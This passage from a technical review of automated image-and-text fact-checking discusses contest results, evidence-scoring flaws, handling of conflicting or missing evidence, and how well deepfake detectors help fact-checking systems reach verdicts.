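4. Gemini picks the ten most useful of the 20 pairs, chooses a verdict and writes a justification. It answers "refuted" because the baby is not the woman's child and the story began on a satirical website.

The three reports were useful. In a test with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, they raised the contest score from 51.6% to 55.4%.

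In this example, the system's sources included Snopes, Africa Check, The Quint and Vishvas News, which had all debunked the photograph, so others had already done much of the checking. The organizers say they excluded fact-checking sites from the knowledge store, but the filter clearly missed some.

REVEAL searched for earlier debunkings by adding words such as "hoax" and "fact check" to its queries and ranking known fact-checking sites higher. This sometimes made it too likely to refute claims. One supported claim was that Finland's Kummakivi rock had rested on another rock for 11,000 years, but REVEAL labelled it "refuted" after finding a source that gave 11,500 years.

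### Better scraping and more image searches

The organizers had collected 786,022 web addresses for the test claims through text searches but extracted usable text from only 503,006 of them. Some pages required a login, and others yielded only menus and cookie notices. HUMANE reopened the failed pages with Playwright, a program that controls a real web browser and loads content that a simple download misses. This raised the average per test claim from 1,429 to 1,789 usable documents for text searches and from 23.5 to 27.2 pages for reverse image searches.

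The extra text improved results modestly. On the development set, it raised the evidence score by 3.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.8 points with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Contest scores rose by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the three models tested, about as much as they varied from run to run. Because all three models improved, better scraping probably did help, but it explains little of HUMANE's 20-point lead over third place.

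There is less evidence that using several reverse image search engines helps. The organizers used Google Cloud Vision and conclude that additional engines are crucial, citing CTU AIC's use of Google Lens. But Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, say they replaced the organizers' image-search pages, which lacked source addresses, with results from Google Lens, rather than combining the two. They also did not test their system without the image search.

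Google Lens often found nothing for older claims or graphic images, and many of the pages it did find were Facebook or Instagram posts that the system could not read. A single search fails completely for about one image in eight, so a second search engine could plausibly find some of the missing pages. The contest did not measure how many verdicts a second engine would change.

### Where the evidence score and people disagree

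To test the automatic evidence score, five teams rated evidence from one another's systems. The organizers picked 25 claims per team, and two teams rated each piece of evidence from 0 to 5 for how fully it covered the reference evidence. Spearman's correlation between the two human ratings was 0.50. The correlation between the human ratings and the automatic score was 0.31, lower than the 0.40 in the 2025 text contest.

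For HUMANE's evidence alone, the correlation was only 0.06, probably because HUMANE submitted text without images, while many reference statements include the photograph from the claim. If a system writes that the Harris photograph appeared in 2016 but does not attach it, a human rater would give full marks because the fact is right and the photograph is already part of the claim. The scoring program may cancel the text match because the image is missing.

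The program cannot have done this every time. Nearly two thirds of the annotators' questions concern an image, so under a strict image requirement HUMANE should have scored well below 0.54 for evidence, the highest evidence score in the contest. An inconsistent penalty would explain the near-zero correlation better than a uniform one, because a uniform penalty would lower the scores but change their order less.

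Human raters agreed only slightly less about HUMANE than overall (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.50), though the organizers suggest this is because text-only evidence is inherently hard to judge. Most of the problem seems to come from the automatic score, although 25 claims are too few to measure the gap precisely. HUMANE's evidence doesn't fully explain the problem either, because the automatic score's correlation with human ratings was still only 0.37 for the other four teams together.

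This matters for systems other than HUMANE too, because using only text as evidence is a reasonable design. The system in *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims* (Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues, 2026) also searched with images but based its verdicts on text alone.

The format of the evidence can also change the score. On the development set, CTU AIC's system scored 31% when it submitted only its answers and 39% when it put the question before each answer. Part of that difference is justified, because an answer such as "in 2016" means little without its question.

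Human raters gave HUMANE the highest average coverage score, 4.0, which supports its first place. But they put CTU AIC second with 3.8 and ADA-AGGR third with 3.5, although ADA-AGGR's automatic evidence score was much higher than CTU AIC's. CTU AIC's evidence was probably better than its contest score suggests.

### RW-Post: separating search from judgment

The AVerImaTeC baselines did far better when given reference evidence, but the gap is hard to interpret because the contest score combines verdicts with evidence. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scored verdicts alone, which makes it easier to separate retrieval errors from judgment errors.

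RW-Post contains social media posts with images that Snopes checked between 2017 and 2024. GPT-4o extracted each post, the reasoning and the linked evidence from the Snopes article. The team removed posts whose image did not matter to the claim and images that carried a stamp such as "fake". The main test has 1,268 posts labelled true, false or unproven.

Xu and colleagues tested the small model GPT-4o mini with no evidence, with the evidence from the Snopes article and with open web search. For the search, they built AgentFact, which plans what to check, searches the web for text, runs a reverse image search and searches again if its confidence is low. It is not allowed to use fact-checking sites or any page published on or after the date of the Snopes article.

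| What GPT-4o mini received | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Post text | 30.6% | 26.3% |
| Post text and image | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| Open web search (AgentFact) | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Post text and supplied evidence | 84.5% | 67.8% |
| Post text, image and supplied evidence | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Always "false" | about 64% | about 26% |

The last row is calculated from the scores for the separate verdicts, which imply that about 64% of the test posts are false. Without evidence, GPT-4o mini labelled most posts true and got only 7.5% of the false ones right. AgentFact was still less accurate than labelling every post false, but its macro-F1 was much higher, so it could tell true posts from false ones to some extent.

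AgentFact got 42% of the posts wrong. With the supplied evidence, the same model got 15.5% wrong, so better evidence could remove almost two thirds of the errors. This supports Tariq and Kementchedjhieva's view that finding specific evidence is a bigger obstacle than reasoning about it.

Macro-F1 shows a different balance between search and judgment errors. Supplying the evidence raised the score by 19 points over AgentFact, but left it 32 points short of perfect, mainly because the model handled the rare "unproven" posts badly. Finding evidence is the larger problem for posts that are clearly true or false, but judging the evidence remains a serious problem when it is inconclusive.

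The comparison probably makes judgment look easier than it is. GPT-4o took the supplied evidence from a finished fact check, in which a journalist had already picked out the relevant facts. A system that searches the web must find those facts among irrelevant or misleading pages, and the comparison counts mistakes in that sorting as retrieval errors. The leading models of late 2026 are also much stronger than GPT-4o mini and might make fewer errors of both kinds.

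A system can reach the correct verdict in this test using weak evidence. One post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact correctly labelled the claim false, but its main evidence was the title of a stock photo page showing death row inmates. The Snopes journalist had found the photograph's original caption, which identified the event as a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou and described the people as convicted criminals.

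## When the sources disagree with each other

AVeriTeC's annotators gave the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to Morgan Griffith's claim that the USA had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. They recorded that total emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The problem is that the claim mentions only the fall, not that any of the recorded figures contradict each other.

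Another annotator could reasonably have chosen "supported". Griffith didn't specify any years, and even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would still have been about 9% below its 2007 level. The verdict depends on how much context a reader can expect from a one-sentence political claim, and more searching would not settle that.

### Disagreement, omission and missing evidence

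The same verdict also covers claims on which sources actually contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency and the BBC took opposite sides, so a checker must decide which outlet to believe. With the emissions claim, by contrast, a checker could believe every source and still not know which verdict to give.

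AVeriTeC's evidence can at least show a dispute like the one over Pogba, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators record several answers to one question.

"Not enough evidence" should mean that a thorough search found nothing decisive, but a system may give this verdict for other reasons. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a follow-up to FEVER, using small evidence collections in which the right passages were easy to find. In its simplest setup, the system returned "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that annotators had decided, although the model had received the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself gave the verdict for 15, and the program's checking rules overturned a definite verdict for the other 18.

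One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that refutes this, and its written reasoning was that the claim was false, but it gave "supported" as its verdict. The rules then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed up "supported". A reader who saw only the final verdict would wrongly assume that the search had failed.

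### How systems score on the two rare verdicts

In the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, systems did far worse on the two rare verdicts than on the common ones. The table gives the AVeriTeC score that Schlichtkrull and colleagues report for each group of claims.

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
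| HUMANE | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Dunamu-ml | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Papelo | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SynApSe | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Average of all entries | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Even at the best scores, 0.31 for not enough evidence and 0.21 for conflicting evidence, most of these claims earn no credit. The scores also don't account for false alarms, so a useless system that labelled every claim "conflicting" would score well in the last column.

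Poor search is only part of the explanation. When contest participants rated one another's evidence, they first chose the verdict it seemed to justify. They judged the evidence to be conflicting in 28 of 278 cases, but the systems that had submitted it answered "refuted" in 15 of those cases and "conflicting" in only ten. The raters found the evidence insufficient in 68 cases, and there the systems answered "refuted" in 41 and "not enough evidence" in 15.

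These systems had the same evidence as the raters but drew a firmer conclusion from it. Guessing "refuted" when the evidence is weak is a reasonable way to score points, because nearly two thirds of the test claims were refuted. But it is a serious fault for someone relying on the answer, because the system presents a guess as a finding.

Results did not improve in the later contests. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.1 on either rare verdict. In the 2026 contest on image-text claims, the best score on conflicting claims was 0.29, from HUMANE, and every other team scored zero. The test set had only seven such claims and HUMANE got credit for two, so a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 4% to 71%. A system with a true rate of 29% would miss all seven about one time in ten, so the other teams were not necessarily worse.

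The organizers' baseline did best on the 21 claims without enough evidence, getting credit for about four. HUMANE, the contest winner, got credit for none of them. Cao and colleagues report that every team let its system use all four verdicts, and that ADA-AGGR and XxP also explained each verdict in their prompts. Neither of those two teams got credit for a conflicting claim.

### Why forbidding the rare verdicts raised scores

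Papelo scored zero on the two rare verdicts in 2024 because its system was designed never to give them. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) compared this version on the first 200 development claims with one that could give all four verdicts, using GPT-4o for both.

| | Four verdicts allowed | Only "supported" and "refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 41.5% | 75.0% |
| AVeriTeC score | 0.245 | 0.495 |
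| F1, supported | 48.6% | 71.6% |
| F1, refuted | 59.3% | 84.1% |
| F1, not enough evidence | 14.8% | 0% |
| F1, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6.9% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 32.4% | 38.9% |

The two rare verdicts apply to 14.6% of claims in the full development set, so a system that never uses them loses at most 14.6 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4o lost far more by using them too often on claims that were simply true or false. Barring it from using them also raised its macro-F1, even though that metric gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones.

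Contest scoring adds to the incentive. If a system estimates a 45% chance that a claim is refuted, a 40% chance that the evidence conflicts and a 15% chance that the claim is supported, its best answer is "refuted", and it gets no credit for reporting that the top two probabilities were close.

However, TUDA_MAI won without a ban, keeping all four verdicts and scoring higher than any other team on refuted claims. But only about two of its 63 points came from the rare verdicts, so improving on them would have done little for its rank. A ban also guarantees a wrong answer for every claim like the one about emissions.

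### Does it help to know who published the evidence?

If two sources contradict each other, one approach is to trust the more reliable one. Ge and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT to test whether language models can do this. Its 3,180 claims come from AVeriTeC and another collection, FactCheckQA, and fact-checkers had found each one clearly true or clearly false. The dataset therefore excludes the claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, and every conflict in it has a right answer, as the Pogba claim does.

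The team selected the conflicts in three steps:

1. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the team saved the top ten Google results.
2. GPT-4 judged whether each page supported or refuted the claim. It did so three times, from the web address alone, from the text, and from the text with written reasoning, and the majority decided. For 611 claims, it found at least one page on each side.
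3. Human annotators read pairs of opposing pages. They confirmed a conflict for 287 claims, fewer than half of those that GPT-4 had picked.

The team ran the searches in September 2024, years after many of the claims. One of its examples includes a page from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization. Some of the conflicts may therefore be between a rumor and its debunking, which is easier to resolve than a conflict between two news reports from the time of the claim.

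Ge and colleagues tested three small open models, giving each the five paragraphs that best matched the question. About four fifths of the correct answers are "no", so accuracy is misleading. One method took a majority vote over the answers a model gave from each paragraph. On the 287 confirmed conflicts, it reached 82.9% accuracy, the highest of the methods without source information, but it got only two more claims right than always answering "no" would. Its macro-F1 was 49.1%.

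The team then added information about the publishers, mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. The table shows the models' macro-F1 with and without the website's descriptions of the sources. In both cases, the models had to explain their reasoning before answering.

| Model | 611 conflicts found by GPT-4: without source information | With | 287 conflicts confirmed by people: without source information | With |
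|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.3% | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2 | 67.7% | 67.8% | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.5% | 73.9% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Always "no" | 44.3% | – | 45.1% | – |

Source information helped in five of the six comparisons, with an average gain of 1.8 points across all six. Ge and colleagues report larger gains, including ten points of F1 for Llama. But each model's best result with source information beats its best result without it by only 0.5 to 2.6 points. Even that range may overstate the benefit, because the team tried 14 ways of adding source information and only four methods without it.

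It mattered where in the process the information came in. Giving the model a description of each publisher along with its paragraph worked best. Using a credibility score to choose the paragraphs often made results worse. That method ranked each paragraph by

score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility

so a paragraph from a respected outlet could push out a more useful one from an obscure website. Mistral's macro-F1 on the confirmed conflicts fell from 67.9% to 64.1% with this ranking.

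Many publishers have no rating, so the team also had a language model write descriptions of them from web searches. These descriptions brought no clear improvement and caused some errors. For example, Full Fact's data indicated that the UK's deficit had come down under the Conservatives, but the model followed Tax Research UK, which took the opposite view, after the generated description presented that publisher as highly reliable.

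A rating also treats an outlet as equally reliable on every subject, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A rating would not help with the emissions claim, because knowing that the sources are reliable does not show whether the omission is misleading.

People found these conflicts hard too. Four researchers in language technology judged 20 of the claims and were right about half the time, with or without source information. They often answered "unsure", which counted against them. The test was too small to show whether the source information helped.

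### When a picture and a text give different answers

A multimodal system may also receive a photograph and a text that support different answers. Several groups tested this in 2026 by creating such conflicts themselves. In one example from *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026), the model must say what color the sky is. The text describes a gray, overcast sky, but the photograph shows a clear blue one. The test measures only which answer the model gives, so neither counts as correct.

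Barua and colleagues gave 2,765 such conflicts to four small open models. They blurred the images or replaced words in the texts, in steps, and the models shifted toward whichever input was still clear. A simple sum predicted most of the variation in their preferences:

preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The prior is the model's leaning when it sees only the question. The researchers measured each kind of evidence by showing the model one input at a time, with positive numbers favoring the text's answer and negative numbers the image's. Suppose the text evidence is +3, the image evidence is −1 and the prior is 0. A model that weights text at 0.65 and images at 1 gets 1.95 − 1 = 0.95, which corresponds to a 72% chance of choosing the text's answer, even though the model gives images more weight.

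Two of the four models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave images more weight. But before any blurring, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, probably because text gives the answer directly while an image has to be interpreted. A model that follows the text therefore doesn't always have a built-in bias toward text.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Modality Preference* that the same model can favor images in one set of conflicts and text in another. The table shows how often four open models answered according to the image or the text on two test sets, MMCD and MC².

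| Model | MMCD: image | MMCD: text | MC²: image | MC²: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93% | 7% | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 93% | 33% | 55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 98% | 2% | 33% | 55% |
| InternVL3 8B | 37% | 63% | 30% | 57% |

A moderately blurred picture lost nearly all its influence. Even at the strongest blur, Qwen3-VL answered 65% of the MC² questions correctly from the image alone, but when a conflicting text came with the same image, it gave the image's answer only 3% of the time. A model checking the Cologne post might likewise be able to read a small street sign from Passau and still accept the caption.

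Instructing Qwen3-VL to rely on the image raised the share of its MC² answers that followed the image only from 47% to 61%. Pan and colleagues raised it to 80% by changing how much weight 30 of the model's attention heads gave to the image and the text. Attention heads are the components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on. Changing them requires access to the model's internals, and someone must still decide which input to trust.

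*CAER* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions that assumed something the image contradicted. Six open models accepted the false assumption in 33% to 74% of cases. InternVL3 did worst, even though it often interpreted the image correctly. For 52% of the images, it answered an ordinary question correctly but accepted the false assumption in the other question.

The order of the inputs can also determine which one a model favors. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two contradictory passages, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of text, like a screenshot of an article. On one of their two datasets, eight models switched from favoring one format to favoring the other when the order changed. Most of the open models leaned toward whichever passage came last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the picture in both orders, while GPT-5.4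 clearly favored the picture when the text came first but was almost neutral when the picture came first.

None of these experiments had models give a fact-checking verdict, and most of the models were small. Developers can still use them as the basis for a simple test, swapping the order of the evidence to see whether the verdict changes.

### One verdict or an account of the disagreement?

A system that reported a disagreement whenever two pages contradicted each other would report far too many. In CONFACT, GPT-4 found opposing pages for 19% of claims that fact-checkers had settled, and people confirmed the conflict for 9%. Presenting all of these claims as open questions would give a false report the same standing as the evidence against it. For the Pogba claim, a reader needs a verdict and the reason for doubting one of the outlets.

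A single verdict works less well for the emissions claim. "Supported" omits the rise in 2018, "refuted" implies that emissions didn't fall when they did, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" leaves the reader unsure what is missing. Graded verdicts like those in VERITAS can mark a claim as partly true, but the reader still doesn't learn what it leaves out. Two sentences would be enough to explain that emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 and that carbon dioxide emissions rose again the year after. If the evidence is missing, it is useful for the system to report what it looked for and where, so that a journalist can continue from there.

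Systems could therefore give a verdict whenever they can explain why one side is wrong, and otherwise set out what each source establishes. The contests give teams little reason to build such systems. In 2026, the organizers required and scored a written justification for each verdict, but did not count that score toward the ranking.

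## Do checks on the image itself improve the verdict?

A fact-checking system can examine the picture accompanying a claim for signs of editing or AI generation before giving a verdict. Some systems already use the result as evidence. Whether this makes the verdict more accurate depends on how well the software detects altered pictures and how the system treats a picture when the software finds nothing wrong.

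### What a deepfake detector measures

Developers train a deepfake detector on genuine and fake images to tell them apart by traces in the pixels, such as unnatural textures, irregular camera noise or a seam around a swapped face. The detector returns a probability that the image is fake. It does not consider the caption or search for other evidence. According to *Fact or Fake?*, detectors do well on standard test collections but much worse on heavily compressed images and on the output of generators they were not trained on.

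Even a perfect detector would not settle whether a claim is true. The photograph in the Cologne post is unaltered, so the correct result is "genuine", but the claim is false. A detector could also correctly flag an image published with a true text, such as a newspaper photograph with a bystander's face blurred or an AI-generated picture illustrating an accurate article.

### MMFakeBench: falsehoods in the text, the image or the match

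Most datasets of image-text claims contain only one type of falsehood. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several in 11,000 pairs, 10,000 of which form the test set.

| Where the falsehood lies | Pairs | How the team made them |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3,300 | A rumor from a fact-checking site, FEVER or ChatGPT, with a real or AI-generated image that seems to support it |
| Image | 1,100 | A true caption with a misleading Photoshop edit or an AI-generated scene |
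| Match between them | 3,300 | Mismatched pairs from NewsCLIPpings, or pairs with a detail changed in the text or the image |
| Nowhere | 3,300 | A genuine photograph with its own caption |

MMFakeBench treats the picture as part of the claim, so it can label a pair false even when the caption is true. In one such pair, the caption says that scenic boats travel the Thames every day. ChatGPT proposed adding the Queen's face to the water, and the image generator Midjourney produced the scene.

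Three deepfake detectors that Liu and colleagues tested reached a macro-F1 of only 24% to 33% at telling true pairs from false ones, compared with 23% for calling every pair true and 41% for calling every pair false. The dataset should have favored the detectors. All its true pairs use genuine photographs, never AI illustrations, so an image correctly flagged as fake always belongs to a false pair.

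A multimodal model did better when it considered what the picture showed. Liu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 34 billion parameters, check the text, then the image, then whether the two matched. When they also had it reason about the image before judging it, its F1 on pairs with a false image rose from 32.8% to 61.7%, and its macro-F1 over all four categories rose from 41.0% to 48.7%.

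This check considers whether what an image shows is plausible, while a detector examines the pixels. A queen's face in a river is implausible even if the pixels show no flaws, and many of the false images in MMFakeBench were designed to contradict the facts. Plausible fakes are harder to catch. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, a ChatGPT rumor came with a realistic AI-generated image that matched it, and LLaVA missed the falsehood at every step.

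### Adding a detector's result to the evidence

*Fact or Fake?*, from February 2026, tested five other detectors alone and then as part of a fact-checking system. In the system's first stage, a multimodal model investigates the text and the image separately, with tools such as web search and image analysis. It tries different sequences of tool calls, scores each for the quality of the search and the strength of the evidence, and continues with the most promising. In the second stage, one model argues against the claim, another defends it, and a third decides.

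In the combined version, the team turned the detector's result and confidence into an item of evidence. The investigating model had it from the start, and the debaters and the judge could cite it too.

The team used MMFakeBench and DGM4, a dataset of about 230,000 news items. The manipulations in DGM4 include swapped faces, altered facial features and captions with an emotional word changed to its opposite.

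| System | MMFakeBench: accuracy | MMFakeBench: F1 | DGM4: accuracy | DGM4: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors, each alone | 0.26–0.79 | 0.26–0.53 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checking with a detector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking without a detector | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The paper reports that adding the detector's output lowered F1 by 0.04 to 0.08 on both datasets. One failure shows how this can happen. Someone had swapped a face in a news photograph so smoothly that the detector classified the image as real with high confidence, and the system then stopped examining it early. The web search found no problem either, because the caption was accurate. Both debaters cited the detector's result, and the judge ruled the image-caption pair real.

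The paper concludes that pixel-level signals do not reliably help to verify claims, but the detectors it tested gave the system almost no information. Their recall, averaged over real and fake images, was between 0.49 and 0.53 on both datasets, and random guessing gives 0.50. The experiment therefore shows only that a nearly random signal with a confidence score can mislead a fact-checking system, not what a good detector would add.

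The gap between the detectors and the fact-checking system is also uncertain. On a test set that is 70% false, a detector with an average recall of 0.53 can be at most about 72% accurate, but the paper reports 79% accuracy for one such detector. The team may have scored the detectors against different labels, such as whether the image alone was fake. The comparison between the two versions of the fact-checking system does not depend on those figures.

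A working detector would be most useful on DGM4. A web search can confirm that a politician attended a summit but will rarely reveal that software has changed the politician's expression in a photograph of the event. That probably helps explain why the evidence-based system reached an F1 of only 0.55 on this dataset.

### What happens when the authenticity label is correct

*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether knowing an image's authenticity is useful by giving a model the correct label instead of a detector's prediction. Its dataset has 4,982 images and 6,980 claims in ten languages, taken from the work of 22 fact-checking organizations.

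Two multimodal models received an image and a claim, along with different pieces of added information. "Context" in the table means the image's origin, including its source, date, place, people and event. "Predicted" information came from other models, and "true" information from the fact-checking articles.

| What the model received | F1, GPT-4o mini | F1, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image and claim only | 71.9% | 68.8% |
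| Plus predicted authenticity | 72.3% | 62.9% |
| Plus true authenticity | 69.7% | 64.9% |
| Plus predicted context | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| Plus reverse image search results | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Plus true context | 88.9% | 84.1% |
| Plus true context and location check | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| Always "false" | about 82% | about 82% |

The last row is an estimate. The paper's figures for accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if the F1 score covers a single verdict, evidently "false", which applies to about 70% of the claims. If so, both models did worse than always answering "false" would have, until they received the true context.

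Both models performed worse when given correct authenticity labels. GPT-4o mini's recall fell from 71% to 66%, while its precision rose by about one point. If those figures describe false claims, the model detected fewer of them, but a slightly larger share of the claims it called false were actually false. It probably treated "authentic" as evidence that the claim was true, which is wrong for every miscaptioned photograph and would remain wrong with better detectors.

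True context helped far more, adding 17 points for GPT-4o mini and 15 for Qwen. This agrees with the COVE experiments on 5Pils-OOC, where a language model judged nearly all captions correctly once it was told where the photograph came from. In both cases the information came from a finished fact check, so it often contained the refutation.

Predicted context helped less than the search results the models derived it from. Summarizing those pages as a date, a place and an event evidently introduced errors or lost useful details. A system may therefore work better if it passes the pages directly to the model that chooses the verdict.

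The location check tests whether a photograph matches a map or satellite view of a proposed place. Journalists use this method, for instance by comparing the roads under a bridge with those on a satellite image. The check appears to add nothing in the table, but the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit, because only 72 of the 1,478 test images had the necessary data and the true context often included the place already.

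### When a picture is not needed as evidence

Photographs can also serve as evidence for a claim made only in text. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested whether they improve the verdict on claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. Four multimodal models received the text evidence that fact-checkers had selected, either alone or with one image.

All four models were less accurate when given an image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.5% with a picture from the fact check, and to 63.0% with one that a search program had chosen. The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 fell much further, from 49.6% to 46.2% with the fact check's picture and 41.2% with the search program's.

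Adding pictures lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. On the 1,490 validation claims, it corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two annotators looked at those 112 pictures and judged 80 unnecessary, because they repeated the text or were irrelevant. Many images in fact checks are like this, such as a portrait of the person who made the claim.

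Some claims can't be checked without the image. One example is the claim that, in an episode of *The Simpsons*, Mayor Quimby announces from the Bahamas that he has canceled his trip there. The supplied text was about the mayor of Austin, Texas, who was on vacation in Mexico when he urged people to stay home. Only a subtitled frame from the cartoon shows what Quimby said.

The paper's system, AMuFC, therefore uses one model to write a short assessment of whether the image is needed. A second model receives this assessment with the claim, the text and the image, and chooses the verdict. The table shows the effect of using the assessment in different ways.

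| How the system used the assessment | Accuracy with fact-checkers' evidence | Accuracy with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 56.3% | 47.7% |
| Remove images judged unnecessary | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| Keep the image and add a label, needed or not | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| Keep the image and add the written analysis (AMuFC) | 61.2% | 54.6% |

Removing irrelevant pictures produced only 1.1 to 1.5 points of the total gain of 4.9 to 6.9, which suggests that they were not the main problem. The written analysis probably helps in other ways. The model that wrote it, a version of Llama trained on analyses by GPT-4o, was also given the claim and the text evidence, so it could point out what mattered in them. AMuFC's advantage is therefore only partly evidence for using images selectively.

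The claims in this study don't depend on whether a picture is genuine, so the results don't apply to deepfakes. They show that adding an image to the evidence has a downside, even when the image is authentic and a journalist chose it.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Another approach is to train a classifier on the image and text together to learn which features indicate a false pair. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) compared 225 such designs on each of three datasets: MMFakeBench; MiRAGeNews, which tests the detection of AI-generated news images and captions; and VLDBench, which has 31,339 news articles with images. None of the designs searched for evidence, so they are all content-only detectors.

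Each design used existing models to turn the image and the text into lists of numbers, then trained a small classifier on the result. The designs differed in when they combined image and text. "Early fusion" joins the two lists before classification. "Mid fusion" and "late fusion" classify the image and the text separately, then combine the scores or probabilities.

Early fusion was best on average, but only by about two points of precision. The choice of dataset mattered much more. The next table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random false pair as more suspicious than a random true one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, whatever the proportion of true and false pairs.

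| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 82.9% | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| MiRAGeNews | 69.3% | 94.6% | 48.9% |
| VLDBench | 54.7% | 53.1% | 68.4% |

Classifiers trained on MiRAGeNews did very well on other examples from that dataset but failed on VLDBench. Transfer worked best between MiRAGeNews and MMFakeBench, perhaps because both contain AI-generated images, but the transferred classifiers still scored 14 to 27 points lower than classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset.

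When Sharma and Patil removed the image at test time, accuracy fell by 27 points on MiRAGeNews, 14 on VLDBench and 10 on MMFakeBench. Removing the text lowered accuracy by only 9, 3 and 5 points. They conclude that visual evidence often contributes more than text. But a classifier can depend heavily on an image without checking anything in it, for example by learning the look of a particular image generator or the type of photograph that one source uses. Such cues would explain both the large drop without images and the poor transfer.

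Sharma and Patil did not retrain the image and text models, and larger systems might transfer better. Their results still give developers good reason to distrust a high score from a single dataset. Fusion methods differ by at most three points on any dataset, which is far less than the drop in score when the dataset changes.

### When authenticity decides the case

Most of these experiments used datasets in which altered images were a minority or came from older generators. But among the claims that Rothermel and colleagues collected for VERITAS, a dataset built from recent fact checks, the share with AI-generated media rose steadily and passed 25% by the last quarter of 2025. They measured the share before adjusting the mix of true and false claims, so it roughly reflects what fact-checkers were publishing.

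The figure is approximate because language models assigned the labels. When people rated 173 of the same items as genuine, fabricated or uncertain, they agreed with the automatic label for 72.8%. Agreement on whether the text was true was 97.8%. Some items are hard to classify even with full information, such as an unedited recording of a staged scene or a real screenshot of a post containing a fabricated photograph.

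Rothermel and colleagues record the media's authenticity but exclude it from their overall score, which depends on whether the media's context, the statement and its omissions are acceptable. An AI-generated video can therefore accompany an acceptable claim, as long as the text does not present it as something else.

Authenticity matters most when the claim is about the picture itself. Suppose the Cologne post had used an AI-generated video instead of an old photograph. Proof that the video was AI-generated would refute the claim that it shows Cologne that morning, but it would not show whether Cologne had flooded. Similarly, if the only evidence that a politician took a bribe is a fabricated recording, the right verdict on the bribe is "not enough evidence", because the politician may still have taken it.

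Showing that an image is genuine settles much less. It decides the verdict when the claim is that a real recording is fake. For other claims, the system must still establish what the image shows and when it was taken.

Detectors also make mistakes, and the consequences depend on whether they flag a post or pass it. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 posts contain AI-generated media, and that a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 10% of the genuine ones. It would flag 225 posts, of which 150 contain generated media, and pass 775, of which 100 do. A flag would be a good reason to look for the original source, but one in three flags would wrongly label genuine media as AI-generated. A pass would raise the chance that the media are genuine only from 75% to 87%, and would not show whether the caption is accurate.

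Detectors can improve if developers keep them up to date. In *M4FC*, three freely available detectors scored 70%, 60% and 6% on fact-checked images without further training. All three improved substantially after Geng and colleagues trained them on earlier images from the dataset, even though the test images were newer. Such a detector could help a system decide which images to investigate first. The system still should not count "no sign of manipulation" as support for the claim, because that result only means one possible objection is absent.

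## FakeSV: judging short news videos from their content

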